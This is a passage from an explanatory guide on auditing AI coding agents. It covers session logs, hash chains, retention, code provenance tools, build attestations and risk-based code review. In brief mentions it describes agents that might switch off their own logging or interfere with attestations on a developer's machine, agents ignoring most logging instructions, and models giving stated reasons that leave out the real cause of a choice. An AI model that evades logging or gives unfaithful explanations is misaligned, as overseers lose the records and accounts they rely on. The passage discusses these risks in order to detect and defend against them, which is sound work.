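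*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in 81 established open-source projects. It used text patterns for each programming language to find logging statements. In a manual check of 380 diffs, 96% of the matches were correct, and the patterns found 94% of the logging statements.

In 45 of the 77 projects (58.4%) with any logging changes, agents changed logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did. In a typical project the difference was about 16%. Where both groups changed logging, agents made about 30% more logging changes per 1,000 changed lines, mostly because their pull requests were smaller. Among pull requests of more than 2,500 lines, the two groups' rates were nearly identical.

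Agents handled error messages much as people did. They differed more in messages about normal events, which programmers label "info". People used these more than agents did in about a quarter of the projects. The message about ended logins would be an "info" message. An agent that logs only errors would leave no record of the login fault, because no error occurred.

Developers seldom asked for logging. Of 1,308 agent pull requests with a linked task description or an instruction file, 61 (4.7%) had any instruction about logging. Ouatiti and colleagues report that agents failed to comply 67% of the time, but this figure matches only the 15 instructions in task descriptions, of which agents followed five. Instruction files in their data also contained 36 requests to add logging, of which agents followed three. Across both sources, agents followed eight of 49 requests to add or change logging,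 or 16%.

Disobedience may not fully explain this very poor result. The harness may not have loaded some of the instruction files, and a general rule such as "log all errors" may not have applied to every change. The agents also used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are much less capable than current ones.

The study also found that people made 72.5% of the later changes to logging in agents' pull requests, usually without comment, and calls these people "silent janitors". This is weaker evidence of poor work by agents than it sounds, because later commits revised the logging in 77.2% of agents' pull requests that contained logging, compared with 81.6% of people's. The researchers also identified agents by the names on commits, so they would have counted an agent working under a developer's name as a person.

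Ouatiti and colleagues recommend automated checks that block code without the required logging. Such a check could require every function that changes a password to log a message, but it couldn't verify that the message includes anything useful about the user's other logins.

### More text than anyone can read

Full session logs are cheap to store and impossible to read. Models process text in tokens, which in English average about four bytes or three quarters of a word. Suppose a company runs 200 sessions a day and each produces 2 million tokens of text:

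- 200 × 2,000,000 = 400 million tokens a day
- 400 million × 4 bytes = 1.6 GB
- 400 million × 0.75 = 300 million words
- 300 million ÷ 250 words a minute = 1.2 million minutes, or 20,000 hours

Logs from a year of 250 working days would take up 400 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Reading a single day's logs would take 2,500 people eight hours each.

The volume grows if the company stores every raw request to the model, because a harness resends the earlier conversation with each request. In a session with 100 requests, the first prompt may appear 100 times. Khan and K S discarded the text and kept a short entry for each event, which shrank five months of logs from 76.1 MB to 15.2 MB.

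In practice, investigators search the log for specific events, such as every event that touched the session table or every edit that followed a failed command. This works when they already know what to look for, but an engineer who didn't suspect the session table would have no reason to search for it. AI systems can read the whole log, but Chen and colleagues found that they usually miss the decisive step.

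### Tamper-evident logs

A developer, an intruder or an agent with access to a log file could change it after the event. A hash chain makes many such changes detectable by linking log entries in the way that Git links commits. The log stores a hash hᵢ with each entry eᵢ. A hash function H computes it from that entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of text, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Here is how it works for five entries, with invented and shortened hashes:

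| Entry | Event | Original hash | Correct hash after a change to entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria gives the instruction | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | Sub-agent reads the library's guide | 7c90 | 7c90 |
| 3 | New library returns an error | e2b8 | 19d3 |
| 4 | Sub-agent edits `check-login.ts` | 05fa | c667 |
| 5 | Sub-agent makes a commit | 9b3c | 40ae |

Suppose someone changes entry 3 to record that the library worked. The entry's hash should now be 19d3, but the log still has e2b8. If they correct that hash, entry 4's hash no longer matches, because it depends on entry 3's hash. To hide the change, they have to recompute every hash from entry 3 onward.

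Checking the chain is fast. Khan and K S verified 42,398 entries in about a third of a second on a laptop. Their software also detected a change they made to one entry in the middle. This was an easy test, because somebody who can change one entry in a file can often change the rest as well.

Someone who changes an entry and recomputes the whole chain produces a consistent log. The only sign of the change is the latest hash, which is now 40ae instead of 9b3c. Detecting it requires a copy of 9b3c stored where that person couldn't reach it, such as on a different company's server. A saved hash is also needed to detect the deletion of entries 4 and 5, because the first three still form a valid chain. If the company copies the latest hash to another server every hour, an intruder can rewrite without detection only the entries added since the last copy.

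A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If the harness wrongly records that Maria approved an edit, the chain will preserve that mistake. The chain also lacks any event that was never logged. This can happen if a developer runs the agent with logging off, or if the agent turns logging off itself. A company can reduce this risk by recording events in more than one place. If the repository has a commit from the login agent but the session log has no matching run, a record is missing.

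### Secrets and personal data

Session logs are dangerous to keep because the text that makes them useful can also contain passwords and access keys. Khan and K S found strings that looked like these in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of these records were human prompts. The rest were the agent's own messages (654) and the arguments it passed to tools (628), so an agent that sees a key once may copy it many times. Many of the 1,326 records probably contained only harmless look-alikes, but 208 had strings that closely matched the format of real access tokens, with five distinct tokens among them.

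Logs can also contain personal data as a result of routine work. If the login agent looks at a few rows of the session table to learn its structure, any customer details in those rows go into the log. Anthropic warns that any passwords or personal data in its transcripts are unmasked. A session log also records in detail how a developer works, including mistakes they fixed before anyone else saw them.

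One protection is to avoid recording the text, as Claude Code's export does by default. Khan and K S go further and filter each event before storing it. Their software drops prompts, commands and file contents, scans what is left for secrets, and replaces file names with hashes. The resulting log contained no strings that looked like credentials. But an investigator couldn't use it to see the planted sentence in a prompt injection attack, or the error that led the agent to choose tokens.

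A company can keep both kinds of record. The widely readable log holds the events and a hash of each piece of text. The text goes into a separate store that few people can open and that the company clears sooner. If a customer asks the company to delete their data, it can remove the text without breaking the hash chain, because the chain covers only the hash. The company should add a secret random value to each piece of text before hashing it, or somebody could hash likely email addresses and look for a match.

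### How long to keep logs

The intruder's surviving login came to light some weeks after the merge. By then, the default settings might already have deleted the best evidence.

| Record of a Claude Code session | How long it lasts by default |
|---|---|
| Transcript file on the developer's machine | 30 days |
| Transcript in the Compliance API | Six years, or the customer's own retention period |
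| The same, for customers with special health-data protections | At most 30 days |
| The same, for sessions under zero data retention | Not available |
| Events sent to the company's own server | As long as the company decides |

If the sub-agent finished on 12 May and the customer complained on 20 June, the file on Maria's machine would probably be gone. Anthropic notes that a company can't recover expired transcripts by lengthening the retention period later. Even under zero data retention, an arrangement for customers who don't want Anthropic to keep their data, Anthropic may keep a session for up to two years if it flags a violation of its usage policy.

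A leak would expose more if records were kept longer, so a single retention period for everything is a poor choice. A company could keep short event records for as long as the software they describe. For the full text, it could use the time its faults usually take to surface as a starting point. Thirty days is long enough for a fault that breaks the website at once, but not for one that customers notice only after somebody leaks a password.

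### Is the agent's stated reason the real one?

The sample record includes the agent's stated reason for the edit, that the new library has no session table. This may not be why the design changed, because a model produces its explanation the same way it produces the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that the stated reason is what determined the choice.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they arranged the prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave plausible arguments for A and almost never mentioned the pattern. The models were much weaker than today's, but the experiment shows that a convincing explanation can leave out the main cause of an answer.

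The thinking text might help, since the model generates it before it acts. But investigators can't get it from Anthropic's Compliance API, which never returns it, or from Claude Code's export, which always removes it. Even a full copy would need checking, just like the model's other text.

A reason the agent wrote before the edit is better evidence than one it gives weeks later, because only the earlier reason was part of the model's input when it chose the edit and could have influenced that choice. The investigator can check either reason against the rest of the log. If event 180 shows the new library rejecting the session table, the stated reason at least describes something that happened. If the log has no such error and the library's guide describes a session table, the reason is wrong.

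The company could test whether the error mattered by running the agent many times with it and many times without it. If the agent switches to tokens in 17 of 20 runs with the error and in 4 of 20 without it, the error makes the switch more likely. If the counts are 17 and 16, the agent probably had another reason or would have chosen tokens anyway. The test needs the same model, harness and context as the original run, so it is possible only if the log recorded their versions and the vendor still offers the model.

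## Linking code to the instructions and evidence behind it

A session log lists events in chronological order, which suits someone who already knows which run to examine. Investigators more often start from the code. Suppose an engineer finds the line in `check-login.ts` that accepts any token until it expires and wants to know why the agent wrote it that way. Git's blame command shows the commit that last changed the line, but if that commit combines 300 edits from one run, the engineer still has to search the log for the right one. Provenance that links each piece of code to the instruction, plan or test result it came from shortens this search.

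### TraceCoder: keeping the failed test with the code

*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that works in rounds. One model call writes a program from a description of the task, and another writes tests aimed at code that existing tests don't cover. The software then runs all the tests, and for each failure a further call returns a corrected program with an explanation of what was wrong. The loop ends when every test passes or after a set number of rounds (six in the experiments).

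Many agents work roughly like this, but they don't keep the failed tests once the code works. TraceCoder stores the failures in a database with the code, so it needs a lasting way to refer to each piece of code. It divides a file into snippets and gives each one a key, a short string of characters. Sorting the keys (digits first, then capitals, then lowercase letters) puts the snippets in file order. Line numbers are unsuitable because inserting a line at the top of a file changes the number of every line below it.

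The first snippet gets the key V, from the middle of the 62 available characters. A snippet added after it gets k, halfway between V and the end, and one inserted later between V and k gets c. If no character is left between two keys, as with c and d, the new key is longer, such as cV, which sorts between them. The paper proves that a new key always exists between any two others, so an edit in one place never changes the keys elsewhere.

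Suppose TraceCoder had written part of the website's login check, and in round 2 a test found that the code accepted an expired token. The database would then contain these rows:

| Key | What the snippet does | Created in round | Disabled in round | Replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | Reads the token from the request | 0 | | |
| k | Checks the token's signature | 0 | 2 | |
| o | Checks the signature and the expiry time | 2 | | k |
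| s | Loads the customer's account | 0 | | |

The software corrects a snippet by marking the old one as disabled and adding the correction under a new key, so it never overwrites anything. An engineer can reconstruct the file as it was after any round from the snippets that existed and weren't yet disabled. These are V, k and s after round 1, and V, o and s after round 2. Deleted snippets also stay in the database, along with the failure that led to the deletion.

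For every snippet that a repair changes, TraceCoder stores the test that failed, the round, the test's output and the model's explanation. The output goes straight from the test tool to the database without passing through the model, which makes it better evidence than the explanation. An engineer who wants to know why snippet o exists could run this query:

```sql
SELECT round, benchmark_id, failure_output
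FROM snippet_failure
WHERE file_id = 12 AND position_key = 'o';
```

The query might return round 2, the test for expired tokens, and the failure message "expected the login page, got the account page". Repeating the query for k, the key that o replaced, returns any earlier history.

Alssadi and colleagues tried the system on 30 small programming tasks, with Grok-3-beta writing the code and DeepSeek-V3 writing the tests. On average, 30% of a program's snippets had at least one stored failure. In an earlier set of 20 tasks, with Gemini 2.0 Flash writing both the code and the tests, the average was 20.7%. A typical database took up only about 50 KB.

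The percentage rises when the model's first draft is worse, so a higher one isn't necessarily better. A program that passes every test at the first attempt has no stored failures, and therefore no stored reasons. Seven of the 30 programs have changed snippets although they supposedly needed no repair. Every program's percentage in that experiment is a multiple of 25, which suggests that most had only about four snippets. A stored failure would then explain why a quarter of a program changed, which is much less precise than explaining one line.

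In several runs, the model that wrote the tests made a mistake in the expected output, and the agent noticed only when a fix for one test made others fail. The database can therefore accurately record a mistaken test as the reason for a piece of code.

In the login example, TraceCoder's usefulness would depend on when the agent chose tokens. If a failed test made the agent switch from the session table to tokens, the database would contain that failure. But if the first draft already used tokens, an engineer would learn only that no test had failed because of them.

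### AuditCoder: giving every piece of code an owner

Huang, Zhou and Lyu (2026), in *AuditCoder*, start from the plan, so that code has a recorded purpose even if it never failed a test. Before any code exists, a model breaks the task into subgoals and gives each one a permanent identifier. A subgoal's record includes its purpose, where its inputs come from, what to check, and a contract that sets out its inputs, its outputs and the conditions it must satisfy. The subgoals form a task graph, which records both the larger goal that each one belongs to and the other subgoals it depends on. Here is what it might look like for the change-password page:

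| Subgoal | Purpose | Part of | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Change a customer's password | | |
| S1 | Check the current password | S0 | |
| S2 | Save the new password | S0 | S1 |
| S3 | End the customer's other logins | S0 | S2 |

Models then write the code for each subgoal. An ownership map assigns every function, including small helpers and the code that connects the parts, to exactly one subgoal. An engineer can trace a piece of code to its subgoal, and from there to the contract, the check results and any repairs.

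The map also limits what a repair may change:

1. The system runs a fixed list of checks and takes the first one that fails. The list contains the examples that came with the task, followed by boundary cases that the planner added.
2. Fixed rules look for the responsible subgoal. For example, if the program crashed in a particular function, the rules select that function's owner. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the system leaves the program as it is.
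3. The system declares which subgoals the repair may change, either a single one or a whole branch of the graph. To go beyond this scope, it must first record which other subgoals are affected and why.
4. A model rewrites the code within the scope. All other code stays exactly the same.
5. The system runs every check again. It keeps the repair only if the results are better than before, and otherwise restores the old code. The attempt stays in the history in either case.

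Huang and colleagues ran this process on 200 tasks from APPS, a collection of Python programming problems, with a DeepSeek model. At first, 52 programs failed. The system declared a scope for 44 of them, kept 30 repairs and reversed the other 14. All 30 repaired programs then passed tests the system had no access to. The scopes contained 22% of a program's subgoals on average, but the kept repairs changed about 56% of the lines, because one subgoal can account for most of the code in a small program.

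The researchers then audited the records of all 200 programs. On average, 97.25% of a program's final records for its lowest-level subgoals had something in all four required fields: code, contract, source of the inputs and check results. This average gives each program equal weight, regardless of how many records it has.

The figure measures whether the fields are filled in. The audit didn't assess whether their contents were right. A mistaken contract counts as complete, and so does a check result that rejected the code. If the planner in the login example had omitted subgoal S3, the records for the other subgoals could all be complete, and none would show that it was missing.

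The audit also checked whether the records were consistent. In 185 of the 200 task graphs, every reference led to an existing subgoal and there were no similar structural errors. Of 490 pieces of code, 480 took the inputs listed in their contracts.

To test whether AuditCoder selects the right code to repair, Huang and colleagues planted one fault in each of 100 working programs. Equal numbers of faults caused crashes, wrong answers, broken contracts between two parts, and excessive slowness. AuditCoder declared a scope for 93 programs, and manual inspection found that the scope included the faulty code's owner in 88 of them. It repaired 85 programs.

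Two other systems, MapCoder and CodeSim, repaired 86 and 87 programs without keeping such records, and a third, AgentCoder, repaired 70. AuditCoder's records didn't lead to better repairs in this test than those of MapCoder and CodeSim, and it used 8% to 13% more tokens for its repairs than they did. The records' value would have to come from helping people review and maintain the code, which the researchers haven't measured.

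### What small benchmarks leave out

In their experiments, TraceCoder and AuditCoder wrote small Python programs from scratch rather than changing a large existing codebase with many interdependent files and years of earlier decisions. Code in such a project has no keys or owners. A company could assign them afterwards, but it would have to guess the reasons for most of the code. People and other agents would also edit the same files without using either system, and each of those edits would leave a gap in the history.

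The planted faults are also easier to attribute than the login fault because each came from one change and had one owner. The surviving logins could result from pull request 3 or pull request 5, which are in different repositories, and no subgoal covered the behavior that disappeared. Both systems begin a repair only when a check fails, but all the company's tests passed.

Keeping deleted snippets, as TraceCoder does, would still help in a large project. The fault comes from a deletion that the old library used to perform, and an engineer who looks only at the current code won't see that deletion.

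### Attribution in ordinary Git repositories

Most companies won't replace their agents with research prototypes, but they can add provenance tracking to their existing agents and repositories. The simplest form is attribution, which records whether a person or an agent wrote each line, and in which session.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for recording where code came from, so that a company can read records from several vendors' agents in the same way. A record can identify a revision of the code and list, for each file, the conversations that produced parts of it. Each conversation's entry can include a link, the model, the line ranges, and whether the code came from a human, an AI, a mixture or an unknown source. To look up a line, a tool runs blame to find the revision that last changed it, gets the record for that revision and file, and selects the range that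 contains the line.

Cognition (2026), an AI company that supports the Agent Trace format, argues that Git commits hold little more than line differences because developers in 2005 sent each other patches by email. Adding every prompt as a comment would make the code hard to read, so Agent Trace links to the conversation instead.

An Agent Trace record can follow the format and still be nearly useless. The smallest valid entry records only that an AI wrote, for example, lines 1 to 50 of a file at a certain time. It doesn't identify the model, revision or conversation. A company that buys a tool because it supports Agent Trace should also check which optional fields the tool fills in. The format is an early draft, and Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), a software consultancy's assessment, reports only early interest from teams.

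Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that is now part of OpenAI, already collects this information from many agents. It runs before and after each edit an agent makes. Before the edit, it marks anything changed since the last one as human work, and afterwards it marks the new lines as the agent's. When somebody commits the code, Git AI combines these marks into a Git note, a piece of text attached to a commit without altering it. Suppose the agent wrote lines 10 to 25 of `check-login.ts` for pull request 3, and Maria then corrected line 18 by hand. A simplified note would look like this:

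```
src/check-login.ts
  run_4417   10-17, 19-25

run_4417
  agent: login-agent
  model: example-model 3.2
  person: Maria
  transcript: (link)
```

The transcript stays outside the repository. This keeps secrets out of the shared code, but the link stops working once the company deletes the transcript. Git AI's *Changelog* reports that newer versions link each line to the exact tool call that produced it. With that link, the engineer could go directly from line 14 to event 212 in the session log, where the sub-agent made the edit.

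Git AI relies on what agents report rather than guessing from the code whether an AI wrote it. When Codex and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool renamed some tools, and Cursor added a new editing tool, Git AI silently missed edits until its developers released a fix. A line with no AI attribution may therefore have come from a person or from an agent whose latest update broke the tracking.

Line-level attribution also shows little about how a design developed over a session. con/serve's *Git AI*, a guide for research software projects, suggests using such attribution for compliance and statistics, and a second tool that keeps complete sessions for review and debugging.

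### When code moves or its history changes

Git notes refer to a commit by its hash. Several everyday Git operations replace a commit with a new one that has a different hash, and the note stays with the old commit unless a tool copies it. Git AI handles the common cases as follows:

| Operation | Problem for attribution | What Git AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Squash: combine several commits into one | The notes belong to commits that aren't on the main branch | Merges the notes and attaches the result to the new commit |
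| Rebase: reapply commits on top of newer code | The commits get new hashes, and lines may move | Copies the attribution that applies to the final diff |
| Cherry-pick: copy a commit to another branch | The copy has no note | Copies the attribution for the inserted lines |
| Amend: correct the latest commit | The corrected commit has a new hash | Merges the old attribution with the new |
| Rename a file with `git mv` | The note gives the old file name | Lists this as a known gap |

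Squashing on a hosting platform's website is harder to handle because it happens on the platform's servers, not where the developer runs Git AI. In October 2025, Git AI warned that such merges didn't update its records. Its later changelog describes fixes for squash merges and for pull requests from copies of a repository, after several teams had found missing or wrong attribution. Git AI also lost some notes in repositories with about 1,000 commits an hour, because so many people were updating the notes at once. It now offers a separate database for such projects.

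Agent Trace leaves each tool to handle rebases and merges. A record can include a hash of the text in a range, so that tools can follow code that moves within or between files. The hash still matches if somebody moves the login check to another file unchanged, but not if they also rename a variable in it.

Other projects avoid relying on the commit's hash. agentdiff, an open-source tool based on Agent Trace, gives every record its own permanent identifier. The record survives a squash, though a tool still has to work out which lines in the new commit the record describes. *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, a draft by Morrison, proposes signing the tree hash, which Git computes from the contents of the project's files. The tree hash stays the same if a squash produces the same files. But it covers the whole project, so a rebase that brings in a colleague's edits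 changes it.

Deleted code is hard to trace with any of these tools because blame works only on lines that still exist. Agent Trace counts a deletion as a contribution, but its line numbers refer to the new version of the file, where the deleted lines have no number. An engineer has to compare the old and new versions to find the commit that removed the code before looking up the session behind that commit.

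### From the commit to the running program

Attribution covers the source code, but customers use a program that a build system compiled or packaged from it. Someone could change the program before it reaches customers, or build it from a different commit. A signed attestation links the finished program to its source.

The usual format comes from in-toto, an open-source framework for recording the steps of software production. Under SLSA's *Software attestations*, an attestation has an envelope, which carries the signature, and a statement. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the statement names a subject, identified by a cryptographic hash, and a predicate, which contains the claims about it. This shortened example is for a release of the account service:

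```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "account-service-2.9.tar",
    "digest": { "sha256": "6f1c..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "externalParameters": {
        "workflow": "release.yml",
        "branch": "main"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "name": "account-service",
        "digest": { "gitCommit": "d40a..." }
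      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "example-build-platform" }
    }
  }
}
```

To check it, the company computes the program file's hash, compares it with the one recorded in the subject, and verifies the signature. It also has to check that the builder, workflow, branch and repository are the ones it expects. Otherwise, it would accept a correctly signed program built from the wrong source.

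How far the company can trust the attestation depends on the system that produced it. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the build was made | Helps prevent mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Reveals changes made after the build |
| 3 | Builds can't affect one another, and build steps can't reach the signing key | Also protects against tampering during the build |

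These levels cover only the build. SLSA has separate levels for source code, which include the two-person rule for approving changes.

### What a valid attestation proves

Suppose the account service's attestation is valid and comes from a Level 3 platform. The engineer investigating the surviving logins can then be confident that the program came from commit d40a and that nobody inserted the fault during the build. This narrows the investigation to the source code, but it leaves most of the auditor's questions open:

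| Question about the account service | Does a build attestation answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which commit did the program come from? | Yes, d40a |
| Which process built it? | Yes, `release.yml` on the named platform |
| Did anyone change the file after the build? | Yes, the hash would no longer match |
| Did anyone review the commit? | No, this needs a record from the hosting platform |
| Which agent wrote the code, and on whose instruction? | No, this needs attribution and a session log |
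| Did the company intend to replace sessions with tokens? | No |
| Does a password change end other logins? | No, this needs a test |

The website and the administration tool each have their own attestation, which covers only that program. None of the three attestations shows which versions were running together when the customer changed the password. SLSA's source attestations could also show that reviewers approved every pull request, but not whether the result was what the company wanted. Under SLSA, the organisation that owns a repository decides what its software is for.

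Two attacks in 2026 involved malicious software with valid attestations. In May, attackers ran their own code inside the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious package files. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and build process, because the packages did come from there. Some reports described them as Level 3 attestations, but the build platform lacked the isolation between builds that Level 3 requires, which would have blocked this method of attack.

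In June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's account to add malicious code to several of the company's repositories without review. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that Red Hat's normal build process then produced packages with valid provenance. A better-protected build process would still have built the malicious code, but a rule requiring proof of review before any release could have stopped the packages.

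Neither safeguard would have stopped the login replacement, because reviewers approved all eight pull requests and the build system worked as intended. Some organisations also have an independent party rebuild a program from the same source and compare the results. For the account service, this would produce a second copy with the same fault.

Attestations can also cover the earlier step, from the agent to the commit. Patchwork, a small open-source tool, can create an in-toto statement with a commit as its subject and information about the agent's session as its predicate. An engineer could start from the running program, use its build attestation to find commit d40a, follow Git's history back to the commit for pull request 5, and use Patchwork's statement to find the session. In an April 2026 version, this feature was off by default because the format was still changing. Patchwork also creates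 its statements on the developer's machine, where an intruder or an agent with enough access could interfere with them.

### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program, usually with their versions and suppliers. Companies use it mainly to find which programs contain a component with a newly discovered security flaw. They can also issue it as an attestation, which ties the list to one exact version of the program. SLSA treats this as separate evidence from build provenance, because provenance doesn't show whether the components are safe.

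If the company in the login example kept an SBOM for every release of the account service, the lists would change twice:

| Releases of the account service | Old login library | New login library |
|---|---|---|
| Before pull request 1 | Listed | Not listed |
| From pull request 1 until pull request 8 | Listed | Listed |
| After pull request 8 | Not listed | Listed |

An engineer could use these lists to find when the new library was added and the old one was removed. But the fault began while both libraries were present, and neither pull request 3 nor pull request 5 required a change to a list of components. An SBOM can't show that the old library also ended old logins.

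Agents can also add outside code that an SBOM leaves out. Tools that read the project's list of packages will find a library that an agent installs, but they will miss a function that the agent copies from the library into `check-login.ts`. A flaw later found in the library may remain in the copy. Line-level attribution would show that the agent added the function, but the engineer would need the session log to find out where the agent got it.

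## Review by risk and review by other AI systems

Attestations can show that reviewers approved all eight pull requests in the login replacement, but they can't make those reviews more careful. People already review changes less closely than approval records suggest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked pull requests from early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, to June 2026. Among those with no sign of AI use, the share formally reviewed by another person stayed at about 80%, but human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate. For pull requests with traceable AI use, comments fell to 36% of that rate. If people can't read every change equally closely, a company has to decide which changes they should read and what will check the rest.

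### What practitioners want instead of pull requests

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, reviewed 50 documents by companies, open-source maintainers and others who are rethinking the process. They started from a news article about Delta, a tool made by the code-editor company Zed, and followed links until two documents in a row added nothing new. They also ran 32 web searches in September 2026, then repeated them in October and added eight more. A document qualified if it dated from October 2025 or later and either proposed or described a change to contribution, review or merging because of coding agents, or had first-hand data on pull requests failing under the load.

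Of 63 candidates, 50 remained, from 31 organisations or individuals. Vendors of software tools published 22 of them, practitioners wrote ten essays, and maintainers of open-source projects wrote nine policies or statements. The rest were six items from the press or analysts and three discussion threads. Two AI models labelled every document separately, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements. The documents named five problems:

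| Problem | Documents that named it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers can't keep up | 35 |
| Nobody keeps the prompts, actions and decisions behind the code | 22 |
| Projects and contributors have no settled expectations of each other | 21 |
| It is unclear who is responsible for a change | 21 |
| Agents' traffic strains the hosting platform | 15 |

Every group of authors mentioned the shortage of reviewers, but their other concerns differed. Lost provenance was discussed mainly by vendors, and it came up in every document from Zed and Entire, whose products store agent sessions. Maintainers discussed expectations of contributors in all nine of their documents and responsibility in seven, but didn't complain about traffic in any. They have to deal with code from strangers, who can now produce it with almost no effort.

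The documents also described six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Documents | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Review prioritised by risk | 14 | Reviewers concentrate on the riskiest changes |
| Restriction | 13 | The project limits who may open pull requests, or how many |
| Session checkpoints | 9 | A tool saves the agent's session with each commit |
| Threads | 8 | Developers review changes inside a conversation with the agent |
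| Prompt requests | 6 | Reviewers examine the instruction before the code, or instead of it |
| Agent identity and scope | At least 5 | Each agent has its own identity and limited permissions |

Of the 44 documents that took a position on pull requests, 12 favored restricting them, 11 favored replacing them, and 18 favored keeping them with extra tools or records. Two favored leaving GitHub but keeping pull requests, and one favored giving up both pull requests and human review. Projects had adopted restriction most often. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for, and the web browser Ladybird accepts code only from its own maintainers. Only Zed reported using a replacement. By mid-September, 33 people had committed 570 changes to Delta's own repository without a pull request.

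Treude and Baltes point out that pull requests combine five roles: merging code, reviewing it, recording reasons, establishing who is accountable, and letting outsiders contribute. They found no replacement documented to fill all five. A new tool may also leave gaps in the existing audit trail. If a developer carefully reviews a change inside an agent conversation, the pull request has no comments, so an auditor who checks only the pull request will conclude that nobody reviewed the change.

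The corpus isn't a representative sample of software projects, and none of its measurements tested whether any of the six mechanisms improves review. The popularity of risk-based review in these documents is therefore not evidence that it works.

### Sorting changes by risk

Risk-based review starts by estimating three properties of a change. Impact is how much harm it could do if it is wrong, reach is how many people or systems it affects, and reversibility is how quickly and completely the company could undo it. The estimate determines how much checking the change gets. A company might use rules like these:

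| Risk | Tests | Approval | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Existing automated tests | An AI reviewer, with people checking a sample | To everyone at once |
| Medium | Also new tests of the changed behavior | One person who knows the code | To a small share of users first |
| High | Also a test of the whole system | Two people, one of whom owns the affected behavior | In small steps, with a rehearsed way back |

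Meta has used a system of this type on a very large scale. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that in one year the number of lines in each human-submitted change rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer by 51%. Taken together, this is about three times as much code per developer (2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Meta's system, RADAR, merges some changes without human review. For a change written by an AI agent from a standing set of instructions, it works like this:

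1. RADAR checks the record of that set of instructions over the past 60 days. There must have been no production incidents and few reverts, meaning changes that somebody later had to undo.
2. It excludes open-source code, code under financial-reporting rules and anything that requires additional review.
3. A machine-learning model ranks the change by how likely it is to cause an incident. For instructions with a strong safety record, the safest 50% of changes can continue. For others, only the safest 20% can.
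4. A language model reads the code and sorts each part into safe and risky categories. It approves the change only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
5. The change merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A change that fails any step goes to a human reviewer.

Changes that people write follow a similar path, but by default only the safest 5% qualify.

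RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. For changes that went through RADAR, the revert rate was a third of the rate for other changes, and the production incident rate was one fiftieth. But RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so much of the difference would exist even if its AI reviewer did nothing. To find out what human review would have added, Meta could send a random sample of eligible changes to people and compare the results. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. They also report that safety held steady after Meta relaxed the threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, but they don't give separate rates for before and after.

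### Eight low scores in the login replacement

Suppose the company in the login example scores each pull request from 1 to 3 on impact, reach and how hard it is to undo, then multiplies the three numbers. A product of up to 6 is low risk, 8 to 12 is medium, and 18 or 27 is high. The person or model doing the scoring is given one diff and its description at a time.

| No. | What the diff appears to do | Impact | Reach | Hard to undo | Score |
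|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds a library that nothing uses yet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Issues an extra token that nothing checks yet | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Swaps one valid login check for another on the website | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | Does the same in the staff tool | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Moves the change-password page to the new library | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | Deletes a table that nothing reads | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
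| 7 | Removes tests for a library on its way out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | Removes a library that nothing calls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Individually, all eight pull requests are low risk. The complete task replaces the way the company checks every login and removes the old table, tests and library. It scores 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, the maximum. Pull requests 2 and 3 score high for reach, and pull request 6 scores high for difficulty of undoing, so these high scores are never multiplied together. No pull request gets a high score for impact, because no diff shows that the old library's deletions are lost.

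A cautious company would probably send anything that touches login code to a person, whatever its score. This sensible rule would catch pull requests 2 to 5, but 6 and 8 look like the removal of dead code, which is on RADAR's list of safe changes. In the original example, people reviewed all eight pull requests, one diff at a time, and approved them. More human attention to each pull request would help only if somebody also considered all eight together.

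### Reviewing the task as a whole

The company could instead group pull requests by the instruction that produced them. If the harness attaches the same task identifier to all eight, the review page can show them together, and the group gets a score of 27 before anyone approves the first one.

A reviewer of pull request 6 asks whether anything still reads the session table, while the group's reviewer, looking at the whole task, can ask what the old login system did for customers and whether the new one still does it. Change-impact analysis across the three repositories could suggest places to look, including the deletion after a password change. The high score would also require a test of the whole system and approval from whoever owns login behavior. An obvious test for that person is to change a password with two devices.

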